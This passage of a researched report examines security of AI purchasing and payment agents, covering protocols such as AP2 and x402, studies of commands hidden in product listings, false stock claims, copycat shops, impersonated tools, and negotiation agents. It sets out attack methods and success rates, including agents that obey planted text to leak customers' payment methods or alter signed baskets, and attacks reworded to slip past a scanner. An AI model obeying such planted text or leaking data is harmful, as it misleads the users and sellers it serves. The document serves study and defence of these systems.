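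The 5.18% figure comes from the harshest simulated conditions with an honest facilitator, including a 5% chance that the blockchain would drop a recent payment. Li and colleagues could not measure how often this would happen on a public network. Waiting for more confirmations cut the failures to almost nothing but raised the time to final settlement from 1.6 to 25.1 seconds. The attack worked every time when a dishonest facilitator approved payments without settling them.

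In the replay test, the researchers sent 1,000 copies of one payment to a test server at once. The server charged a tenth of a cent per response, so its owner would have lost about 25 cents if the tokens had been real. An expensive service with the same fault would lose much more. Web developers already know the fixes. The researchers' own server stopped making duplicate deliveries once it recorded used payments, and leaks from the cache fell from 1,000 to zero when the server marked paid responses as private.

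Developers had often left such protections out. Li and colleagues examined three software kits for building x402 services, including Coinbase's own. All three rejected expired payments, but none tied a payment to the specific product it was meant to buy or marked paid responses as not to be cached, so sellers who build on these kits end up with the same gaps.

Sellers lose in most of these attacks, so the study is poor evidence that principals are less safe when they delegate. The four payment attacks exploit the connection between a web server and a blockchain and don't require fooling a language model. A person who paid through the same software would face the same faults. Agents matter here mainly because they make tiny, frequent web payments practical, which gives more sellers a reason to install the software.

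### Chatbot checkouts and card networks

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025. It connects a chatbot to a shop's own checkout, so a customer can buy without leaving the conversation. The chatbot passes the shop a token from Stripe in place of the card number. At launch, Stripe limited each token to one seller, a set amount and a set period.

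Visa followed on 14 October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which deals with the narrower problem of helping shops recognize agents. Shops already block many automated visitors because some are hostile. Under Visa's scheme, an agent signs its web requests to identify itself. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online guide to agent payments, contrasts this proof of the agent's identity with AP2's record of what the user agreed to buy. A shop can recognize an agent and still receive an order that the user never wanted.

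Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2, since both concern proof of what the user authorized. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for passwordless sign-in, said it would draw on both to write specifications for agent payments. Google donated AP2 to the alliance at the same time. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a working group will review and develop the two contributions, so their details may still change.

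| Protocol | Who holds the key or payment details | What limits spending | Can the payment be reversed? | Who checks the agent's identity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 v0.2 | The user's wallet or the agent's provider signs the limits, and the agent has its own key | Limits on seller, item, amount and time that the user approves | Depends on the payment rail | Shops and payment firms check its key, and may also choose to accept only agents they trust |
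| x402 | The agent or its wallet | The price of each payment and the wallet's balance | Not after settlement is final | Nobody has to, because a valid payment is enough |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Stripe issues a token for the payment details | Seller, amount and time | Under card rules, if the customer pays by card | The shop, which connects to a known chatbot |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's operator holds the key that signs requests | The card's own limits | Under card rules | The shop, from the signature |

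The differences in reversibility matter most for recovery. If a fault made ten thousand agents buy the wrong item by card, banks and shops could return much of the money through a process they already use. With x402, each buyer would have to persuade the seller to send the money back as a new payment.

There is little evidence that AP2 is in live use. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own version because they could find no complete public deployment to test, and Google's sample programs use stand-ins for the payment companies. PayPal says it supports AP2, but this is a statement of plans and doesn't show how many purchases have used it. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider set of rules for online shopping, AP2's mandates are an optional extension. The August 2026 version of UCP activates them only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them, so many agents could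 shop without AP2's protections.

x402 has more visible activity. In April 2026, Li and colleagues counted 13,760 paid services in a public registry. These belonged to only 420 web domains, and one domain accounted for 77.5% of them, so the total says little about the number of independent sellers and nothing about sales. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent-commerce security, judged another system the most mature of those they compared. This was the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain built for payments. It also uses code 402, and it was already running live in early 2026.

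### What a valid signature proves

If every AP2 check succeeds, the shop knows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact mandate, that nobody has changed it since, and that the basket is within the limits. The New York Fed could learn considerably less from the valid credentials on Bangladesh Bank's orders.

The signature does not prove that she understood the limits, or that the terms on her screen were the ones signed. It also doesn't show whether a thief has stolen the key or how the agent chose those three models. Aviv and colleagues conclude that a validly signed purchase may still not reflect the user's wishes if someone manipulated the material the agent had read. A shop with a valid signature may also fail to send the shoes.

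Signed records should help when something goes wrong. The woman in Hastings had only her word against her bank's computer records. Under AP2, the mandates and receipts together show what the customer approved, what the shop offered and what the processor charged. A bank that holds only the payment mandate would still need to get the checkout mandate from the shop or the agent, and the current version provides no automatic way to request it. AP2 also leaves others to decide how long to keep the records and how to settle disputes. Even good evidence may therefore arrive slowly, which would matter if thousands of customers complained in the same week.

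The security of these protocols depends on signatures that nobody can forge. The analyses by Lan, Li and Aviv and their colleagues all assume that the cryptography is sound. AP2's worked examples use elliptic-curve signatures, a common type. Anyone who could forge these signatures could get false mandates past the checks at every shop that relied on them. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no affected algorithm, said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and urged a faster move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which they said do not share the weaknesses.

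## Attacks on what the agent reads before it pays

An attacker who can't forge a signed order can still try to influence the agent through the product pages, messages and tool results it reads while deciding what to buy. If that works, the agent prepares the wrong purchase and every party then signs it correctly.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Most payment software keeps instructions apart from data. It has a field for the supplier's name, and unless the programmers made a mistake, nothing typed into that field can make the software send money. A language model has no such barrier. It receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of words and word fragments, and all of it affects what the model writes next. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the user's words more authority than a stranger's.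 This training usually works, but the software doesn't enforce that priority. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reported.

Security researchers distinguish direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, from indirect injection, in which someone else plants instructions in material the agent reads. Purchasing agents are mostly exposed to indirect injection. According to Anthropic, every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script that a browser agent encounters could contain planted instructions. The agent can also click buttons and fill in forms on an attacker's behalf.

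An agent has to read sellers' listings to learn the price, the size and whether the item is in stock, and some of that information should change what it buys. It therefore can't protect itself by ignoring everything sellers write.

### How a $50 limit became $80

Aviv and colleagues showed how misleading text can lead to a valid payment under AP2. In their scenario, a user asks her agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 and leaves it to work alone. The agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which checks the proposed spending limits against her request. A recent update loosened this checking agent's instructions, so it now accepts a higher limit if the surrounding information seems to justify one.

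The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need a limit as high as $80 and that the payee will be settled at checkout. Its price-quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent's software turns this into a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who gets paid, and the checking agent doesn't object. The trusted surface shows the user these limits, describing them as headroom for a camera expected to cost $50, and she approves them. The merchant later charges $80 for the camera, and every check passes because $80 is within the limit she signed.

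The attack needed the loosened instructions, the misleading terms and the incomplete quote, and it would have failed if any one of them had been missing. The user also had a chance to notice the $80. Aviv and colleagues propose a fairly simple remedy, which is that ordinary code outside the model should reject any maximum above the figure the user gave, and should reject a missing payee restriction unless she explicitly accepted it.

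This was one of five demonstrations in their August 2026 analysis, which catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one configuration. The rating averages a conventional severity score with a score for ten traits of agents, such as autonomy and tool use, then subtracts 3% because nobody has yet seen the attacks in real use. Misleading the agent before anyone signs scored 7.2 out of 10, just over the threshold of 7 for a high rating. Eight outside raters applied the same method to samples of the threats and reached the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. That is good evidence that people can use the scale consistently, but it doesn't measure how often the attacks would work. The researchers ran the demonstrations on a testbed they had built with the necessary weaknesses present, so the results show only that the attacks are possible.

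### Commands hidden in product listings

Two other studies did measure success rates. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a working AP2 shopping agent with every role running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that is now well out of date. Every trial used the same request, for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. In ten ordinary trials, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the product clearly conflicted with what the user wanted.

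In ten further trials, the attacker was a user who tried to talk the agent into revealing other customers' details, and this worked twice. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 51%. Another limitation is that the main measure for the product attack was the ranking, which a shopper could still reject.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman ran a much larger test in September (*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, 2026). (They say the earlier study had no attack-free comparison, but it does report one.) They used Google's sample AP2 software unchanged, added a malicious merchant and put 51 fictional customers in the wallet. Two of their attacks hid commands in the merchant's text.

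One command told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. The agent obeyed in 45 of 50 trials (90%). It leaked a label for a card, such as its brand and last four digits, but not the full number. The other command told the agent to alter the basket, for example by adding an item or raising a price. This produced a false but correctly signed basket in 28 of 50 trials (56%).

These rates are closer to what a persistent attacker could reach than to an average, because the researchers reworded their attacks over three rounds. Success rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the first command and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the second. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, because Google's sample software uses it by default.

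Google's sample agent for purchases made with the shopper present also leaves AP2's optional spending limits empty. In a related test of 27 models, Louck and colleagues checked afterwards which attacks those limits would have stopped. A list of permitted payees would have rejected all 634 payments redirected to the attacker, and a ceiling at the requested price would have rejected all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling would have missed all 597 baskets with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether developers set the limits AP2 already offers. Google accepted the report about leaked payment methods as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it.

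### False facts and copycat shops

The third attack used a false statement about the products instead of a command. The merchant listed two products that fitted the request and claimed, for example, that the cheaper one had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the successor to the sample software's default model, recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 scenarios.

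| Model | How often it recommended the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Larger and more expensive models were not reliably safer. All seventeen Google models fell between 23.3% and 73.3%, and the older of the two Flash-Lite models did much better than its replacement. Claude Opus 5 typically checked availability with the merchant, suggested a third option or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Models can evidently learn to verify a seller's claims, but most of those tested had not.

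Louck and colleagues found a sharper contrast in Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all 8 trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same claim, it followed the claim in all 12. Without the claim, the page never changed the recommendation. Google seems to protect the assistant better against text that users type than against text it retrieves, although shoppers' agents get most of their information by retrieving it. A more expensive version of the assistant followed the claim in 11 of 13 trials. In one of its two refusals, it correctly described the text as a test of prompt injection, so it could recognize the attack, but not consistently.

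A salesman who says the cheaper camera is no longer made will fool plenty of people too, and the study didn't show the same listings to human shoppers. The loss is also modest, since the buyer receives a real product at the advertised price and has only paid more than she needed to.

A fake shop can take the whole payment. In June 2026, ChatGPT listed copies of Russell & Bromley's website. The copies only had to resemble the real shop, so they needed no hidden text, and a filter that searches for planted commands would have missed them. If an agent had bought shoes from one, the fraudsters could have signed the basket with their own key, and AP2's checks would have confirmed that the basket, price and payee matched.

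Checking the seller's identity would help, for example by comparing its web address with a trusted register. AP2 lets a user restrict purchases to named shops, but this does little good if the agent compiled the list from search results and included the copycat shop. The scam-checking service Ask Silver didn't report that any agent had paid one of the shops, so the case is evidence only of how a purchase could start with a fraudulent seller.

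### Tools that an attacker controls

Agents also rely on tools, such as services that quote prices or release payment details. Two of the four remaining demonstrations by Aviv and colleagues exploit this reliance. None of the four depends on text that misleads a language model.

In one attack, a competitor on a shared payments platform runs a tool with nearly the same name as the genuine price-quoting tool, and some of the shopping agent's requests go to the imitation. The imitation returns correct prices, so nobody notices, but it also collects details of live transactions. The competitor then uses these details to call wallet functions it has no right to use, and the wallet provider answers because the request arrives through a familiar channel. In another attack, a wallet provider serves many merchants but doesn't record which merchant each stored approval belongs to. A small shop can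 then obtain the payment token of a rival's customer.

The other two are simpler and don't depend on such tools. In one, careless matching of web addresses lets an attacker move a purchase to the first version of AP2, which lacks the later protections against reuse. In the other, a fraudster with a stolen card runs his own shopping agent, which tells the payment firms that the purchase is low-risk and that the cardholder has already passed an identity check. The sample software doesn't sign these statements, and nobody verifies them.

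Programmers can fix all four by tying each tool to one server, recording who owns each approval, requiring web addresses to match exactly, and accepting risk information only from a signed and authorized source. Most of the threats that Aviv and colleagues rated high are ordinary software faults of this sort, which would remain even if nobody could deceive the model.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The tool was one of Binance's own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive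 Ori Segal argued that hijacking it was the only new part of the theft and that the other steps needed no AI.

The $6.3 billion is nearly 80 times what thieves took from Bangladesh Bank, but it measures the whole operation, so we can't attribute it to the AI tool. Patient deception of employees would be dangerous at any firm that can move so much money. Segal's point is still useful for companies considering AI purchasing agents, because whoever hijacks an internal tool gets the access the company gave it, without needing AI of their own.

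### How often attacks succeed on 2026 models

Models have become much harder to trick with planted commands. Developers now publish the attacks' success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The security firm Gray Swan supplies attacks for some of the tests. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), The Decoder (for Claude Opus 5) and VentureBeat (for Claude Opus 4.6).

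| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | 3.77% per attempt |
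| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injections | 0.21% per attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

The table's results are hard to compare across companies because Anthropic and OpenAI may have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks, and each designed its own internal tests. Comparisons within one company are more reliable, and they show rapid progress. OpenAI's per-attempt rate fell by a factor of about 18 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported that, in its tests of agent safety, Opus 5 improved most in resisting prompt injection.

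The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at the same attack in a restricted coding environment. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time, far less often than indirect ones. TechRepublic also cautions that these percentages describe attempts in a test, not the probability of a breach in real use.

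OpenAI's indirect tests are also little guide to how agents handle false facts, because they use malicious instructions, and a lie about whether a product is in stock contains none. Louck and colleagues tried their false claims on GPT-5.5 but not on Astra, so the 0.21% figure doesn't show how Astra would respond to a seller who lies about availability.

### A thousand attempts

An attack that rarely succeeds against a single purchase can still be likely to succeed at least once across many. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1% and n is 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

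A thousand attempts would succeed once on average. If each agent is allowed to spend £25 on a book, the attacker would make about £25, which may not cover the cost of setting up a fake shop. An attack on an agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers could bring in far more.

Real attempts aren't independent. If attempts against Opus 4.6 had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts. In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. This is probably because the 17.8% average combines situations where the model is easy to fool with others where it hardly ever fails, and repeating an attack in the second kind achieves little. As an extreme example, if one attack text in a thousand always worked and the others never did, an attacker who picked one at random and sent it a thousand times would have a 0.1%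 chance of success. A thousand independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

However, an attacker who sees what failed can improve the next attempt, as Louck and colleagues did, raising their success rate from 32% to 90% by changing only the wording. Attempts against different people may also succeed or fail together if their agents run on the same model.

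Blocking repeated attempts would help a lot if firms could see them. With q at 0.1%, an attacker who gets five independent tries before being shut out has about a 0.5% chance of success. But an agent that ignores a planted command may carry on shopping without anyone recording the failed attack. An attacker can also practise on his own copy of a shopping agent and approach the victim only once he has a text that works. And a blocked seller can return under another name, unless opening a merchant account requires an identity check that is hard to evade. The formula therefore shows why it is risky to rely on a small percentage, but it can't forecast the number of thefts.

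### Defences and what they cost

Training is the most effective protection against planted commands so far. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that searches for injections that work. For its related tests of attempts to get harmful help from the models, it kept some attackers out of training. But shops and payment firms can't choose which model a customer's agent uses. Louck and colleagues found that neither price nor vendor reliably predicted resistance. Two models that cost the same leaked payment methods in 95% and 85% of trials, while a free Google model leaked them in 5%.

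Other defences operate outside the model. CaMeL divides the job between one model that plans from the user's request and another that reads untrusted text but can't act on it. MELON runs the agent a second time and compares the results. Task Shield uses another model to judge whether each action serves the user's task. According to figures that Louck and colleagues collected, CaMeL completes several percentage points fewer tasks, MELON adds seconds of computing time, and Task Shield costs about a dollar per thousand requests. That cost is trivial for a £92 pair of shoes but would double the price of the web requests that some agents buy for a tenth of a cent each. All three defences mainly look for actions that depart from the user's request. They would probably miss a false claim about stock that led an agent to buy the more expensive of two suitable cameras, because either purchase would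 fit the request.

An agent can also stop and ask the user for approval. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. When it gave them a policy on when to ask, the share of tests that ended in an unauthorized transaction fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work. But the model has to decide when the policy applies, and it sometimes gets this wrong even when no outsider has planted a command.

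Louck and colleagues designed a defence for AP2 that leaves less to the model's judgement. Ordinary code compares each step with something the user or the merchant has already committed to, without trying to decide whether the merchant's text is honest.

| Attack | Check | Result | Effect on honest purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up another customer's payment methods | The agent can't name a customer, and the wallet uses the identity from the login | Blocked | No false alarms |
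| Altering the basket | The basket must match a saved copy of the listing, and payment must go to the shop that displayed the item | Blocked for all seven kinds of alteration | No false alarms |
| Steering the choice with a false fact | The agent must ask before it buys anything dearer than the cheapest suitable product | All 68 steered purchases flagged | A question in all 16 cases where the user wanted the dearer product but had set no budget, and in none of the 8 with a budget |

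The whole system ran on a laptop without calling another language model, so it would be cheap to operate. Its scanner, which searches merchants' text for suspicious wording, was much weaker than the rest. It wrongly flagged 12% of honest text in a difficult test. When the researchers let language models see the scanner's verdicts and rewrite the attacks, rewritten versions of 79% of the commands that altered baskets and 17% of those that sought payment methods got past it. Rewording a command doesn't defeat the check that compares the basket with the listing, because the price in the basket stays the same.

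The defence is weakest against false facts. Asking the user helps only if she reads the question, and people who receive many questions may start approving them automatically. The rule also misses a bad product that a merchant offers at the lowest price. Louck and colleagues recommend setting a budget, which removes the unnecessary questions. They believe this leaves the protection intact, but it seems to weaken it. If the runner from the earlier example sets a limit of £100, a seller could steer her agent from a £60 pair to a £92 pair without triggering a question. A tighter budget would limit this loss.

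Developers can look for some of these weaknesses before they release an agent. Aviv and colleagues wrote a scanner that inspects an AP2 system's code, compares the rules its parts follow and runs trial attacks. On their own testbed, it found 14 of 18 applicable threats. The four it missed all involved manipulating what a model reads or how agents interpret one another, including misleading tool descriptions and the gradual weakening of an agent's instructions over a long conversation.

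## Supplier choice, negotiation and invoices handled by agents

A shopper's agent may choose a product and pay for it within minutes. A firm's purchase can take weeks and often passes through several employees, any of whom may stop a bad purchase. An agent could take over the work of one of these employees or all of them.

| Step | Human check an agent may replace | What a self-interested supplier could influence | What an attacker could influence |
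|---|---|---|---|
| Finding suppliers | A buyer knows the trade and asks colleagues | Its wording and its place in the search results | The agent finds a fake company or a copied website |
| Ranking bids | A panel reads the bids and questions odd ones | Flattering claims and a quick reply | False certificates or hidden commands win the contract |
| Negotiating | A negotiator knows when to walk away | Prices creep up towards the buyer's budget | The agent reveals its limits |
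| Signing | A manager reads the terms | Costly terms sit deep in a long contract | A hijacked agent places orders in the firm's name |
| Matching invoices | A clerk compares the bill with the order and the delivery note | Small extra charges | The firm pays an invented or altered bill |
| Changing bank details | Someone phones the supplier on a known number | Very little | Payments go to the attacker's account |

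A firm can delegate some steps to agents more fully than others. A cautious firm might take an agent's advice on suppliers and let it match invoices, but have a person handle changes to bank details.

### Finding suppliers

An agent can search many more suppliers than a human buyer, but it starts without knowing which ones have delivered late, which an experienced buyer may already know. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for testing agents, recreates this problem with 965 offers from 831 suppliers. Prices change as the simulation runs, and agents can check a supplier for warning signs and arrange a backup. An agent that always takes the cheapest visible offer may end up with an unreliable supplier, and one that searches only once may keep buying at outdated prices.

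Searching more widely can also lead to worse choices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft, in which customers' agents looked for a restaurant or contractor that offered everything the customer wanted, and businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. In a test with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100. The customers' total benefit, which is the value of what they received minus the price, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. A seller might exploit this by flooding the results with near-identical listings, though the researchers didn't test that.

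### Ranking the offers

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured what influences an agent's choice among the products it is shown. They built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows and asked three models to buy one. They showed each model nearly 4,000 pages and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, so any consistent difference in the model's choices must come from those changes.

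A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the models chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a typical product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received the product data as a plain list instead of a web page, as they would from many business systems.

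An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of being selected from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Whoever controls the platform therefore has more influence over these agents than most sellers do, though sellers have some too. In a further test, the researchers had another AI system rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, while the best one added 23.6 points.

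All three models are now old, and the study had no human shoppers for comparison, even though people also favour products near the top of a page. But the finding that an update can change which products a model favours should remain relevant to newer models. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. A supplier could lose much of its business overnight because of an update that neither it nor its customers requested.

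In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this kind of influence in money. They showed a model two equivalent products, added one sentence to one product's description and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase measures what the sentence is worth to the seller. The table gives the headphone results for six of the models they tested.

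| Model | "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | "Recommended by audio experts" | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

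The first two columns don't prove that the models are irrational. If 10,000 customers chose the headphones, that is some evidence of quality, and a sensible person might pay more for them. The last column is harder to defend, because GPT-4o would pay 22% more when the same fact was worded positively.

These percentages also depend on how heavily each model weighs price, so a low figure may reflect sensitivity to price rather than resistance to persuasion. Claude Sonnet nearly always chose the expert-recommended product when prices were equal, but stopped choosing it after a small increase in its price. Buecheler and colleagues tested mostly older models, and their figures changed by several points when they reworded the task.

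Companies are already automating parts of supplier choice. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a corporate agent that puts suppliers' bids into a common format and highlights their risks and trade-offs. The paper reports that this agent automates more than 80% of bid analysis. A manager still makes the decision but may read only the agent's summary, so a bidder could sway the decision by influencing the summary.

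A bidder's claims may also be false. In the experiments of *Evolving Deception* (2026), rival bidding agents pitch to a client's agent that sees only their claims, not their true costs or abilities. Buyers in many real tenders start with the same limited information, so they ask for accounts, samples and references. An agent could request these for every bid, but it would also have to confirm them with someone other than the bidder.

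Albania has announced the most ambitious plan to have software judge bids. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had previously helped people obtain official documents as an assistant on the e-Albania website. The government planned to hand over decisions on tenders to it in stages, but Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would prevent manipulation. The announcement therefore shows what the government intended, but is little evidence of whether software can judge tenders safely. Even if software judges the bids, an official who sets its criteria or edits its inputs can still take a bribe.

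### Ordinary bias and deliberate manipulation

An agent that favours suppliers at the top of a list is biased, whether or not anyone exploits it. Manipulation requires someone to supply false or misleading material to change the agent's choice. The difference matters for security because developers may fix one problem without fixing the other.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether businesses could manipulate AI agents that choose suppliers and pay them. They gave some businesses fake awards, invented customer numbers, frightening claims about competitors or planted commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted commands often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

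To test for bias, the researchers recorded which offer an agent accepted when several arrived one after another. Every model strongly favoured the first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could make ten to thirty times as many sales by answering quickly, without lying.

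A firm could remove much of this bias by having its purchasing software withhold all offers from the agent until a fixed time and then show them in random order. Public tenders have long had a similar deadline, before which nobody opens a bid. The agent might still favour the first offer in the list, but no supplier could get that place by using a faster computer. Random order doesn't help against planted commands or false awards, which work from any position.

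Besides position and manipulation, *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models endorsements and decoys as ways to influence a buying agent. Decoys are poor offers that make another offer look better. A supplier could submit them through companies it secretly owns. Human buyers fall for this too, although a buyer who knows the local trade may recognise the owner's name.

### Negotiating

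When the other side can also use software to negotiate, a firm's agent needs to keep to its budget without revealing it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. Each pair negotiated over 50 products at five buyer budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. The lowest budgets made an acceptable deal impossible, so the right response was to walk away.

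The share of deals in which the agent went over budget ranged from 0.4% for GPT-4o mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. A mandate with a maximum price would block all of these payments, because ordinary code would check each price against the maximum.

Buying agents with generous budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked for their budget and they had revealed it. They also bargained less hard, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A firm that gives its agent a high limit to avoid frequent approval requests may therefore pay more even on legitimate purchases. One remedy is to keep the real limit in the code that checks the payment and give the agent a lower target.

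Weaker models also got worse prices. Weak buyers paid a strong seller 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did, while weak sellers accepted prices 7% to 14% lower from a strong buyer. Anthropic found a similar gap in *Project Deal*, where its Claude models traded employees' real belongings. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part and the deals totaled just over $4,000, or about $22 per deal. The stronger model, Opus 4.5, sold items for $2.68 more on average than Haiku 4.5 and bought them for $2.45 less. The people with the weaker agent didn't clearly notice their disadvantage.

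A later study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), used newer models and a problem closer to business purchasing. In 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The researchers gave both sides the formulas for their profit and told them to refuse any deal that would lose money.

The older, cheaper models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6%, and the best models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, never did. This failure seems to be disappearing as models improve. A few lines of code that calculate the profit before signing would catch it in any model.

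Ability had less effect on how the two sides divided the gains. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer received about 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The strongest influence was an instruction about how much importance the agent should give to avoiding delay, which explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could account for. An insider who changed that instruction could cost a firm money on every contract without tampering with any payments. Each deal would still be within its limits, so the firm would notice only by comparing its prices over time.

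Some large firms already delegate negotiation to agents. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, which its own buyers would never have time to do. In *Harvard Business Review* in 2022, Van Hoek and colleagues described an early pilot with simpler software, which reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers it approached and saved Walmart about 1.5%. People negotiated for those suppliers, so the pilot is weak evidence of how Pactum's agents would perform against a supplier's agent that was trying to find their limits.

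### When an agent's agreement binds the firm

If an agent accepts a bad contract, the firm usually won't be able to escape it by arguing that no human agreed to it. The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which the United Nations' trade law commission drafted for countries to adopt, provides that a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes the software's actions to whoever uses the software to perform them.

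Under the model law, the other side also can't rely on an agent's action that the firm could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew that or should have known it. If an agent orders 10,000 sacks of flour for a bakery that normally takes ten, a supplier that has served the bakery for years should realise that something has gone wrong. A supplier that planted a command in its own bid would find it even harder to claim ignorance. But the rule doesn't help a firm whose agent took the first offer or paid 3% too much, because no supplier would have reason to think this unexpected. The model law also has no force until a country enacts it.

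The best-known court decision on the question is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). B2C2 used software to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the market with almost no other offers, and B2C2's program sold ether for about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. The buyers were customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day.

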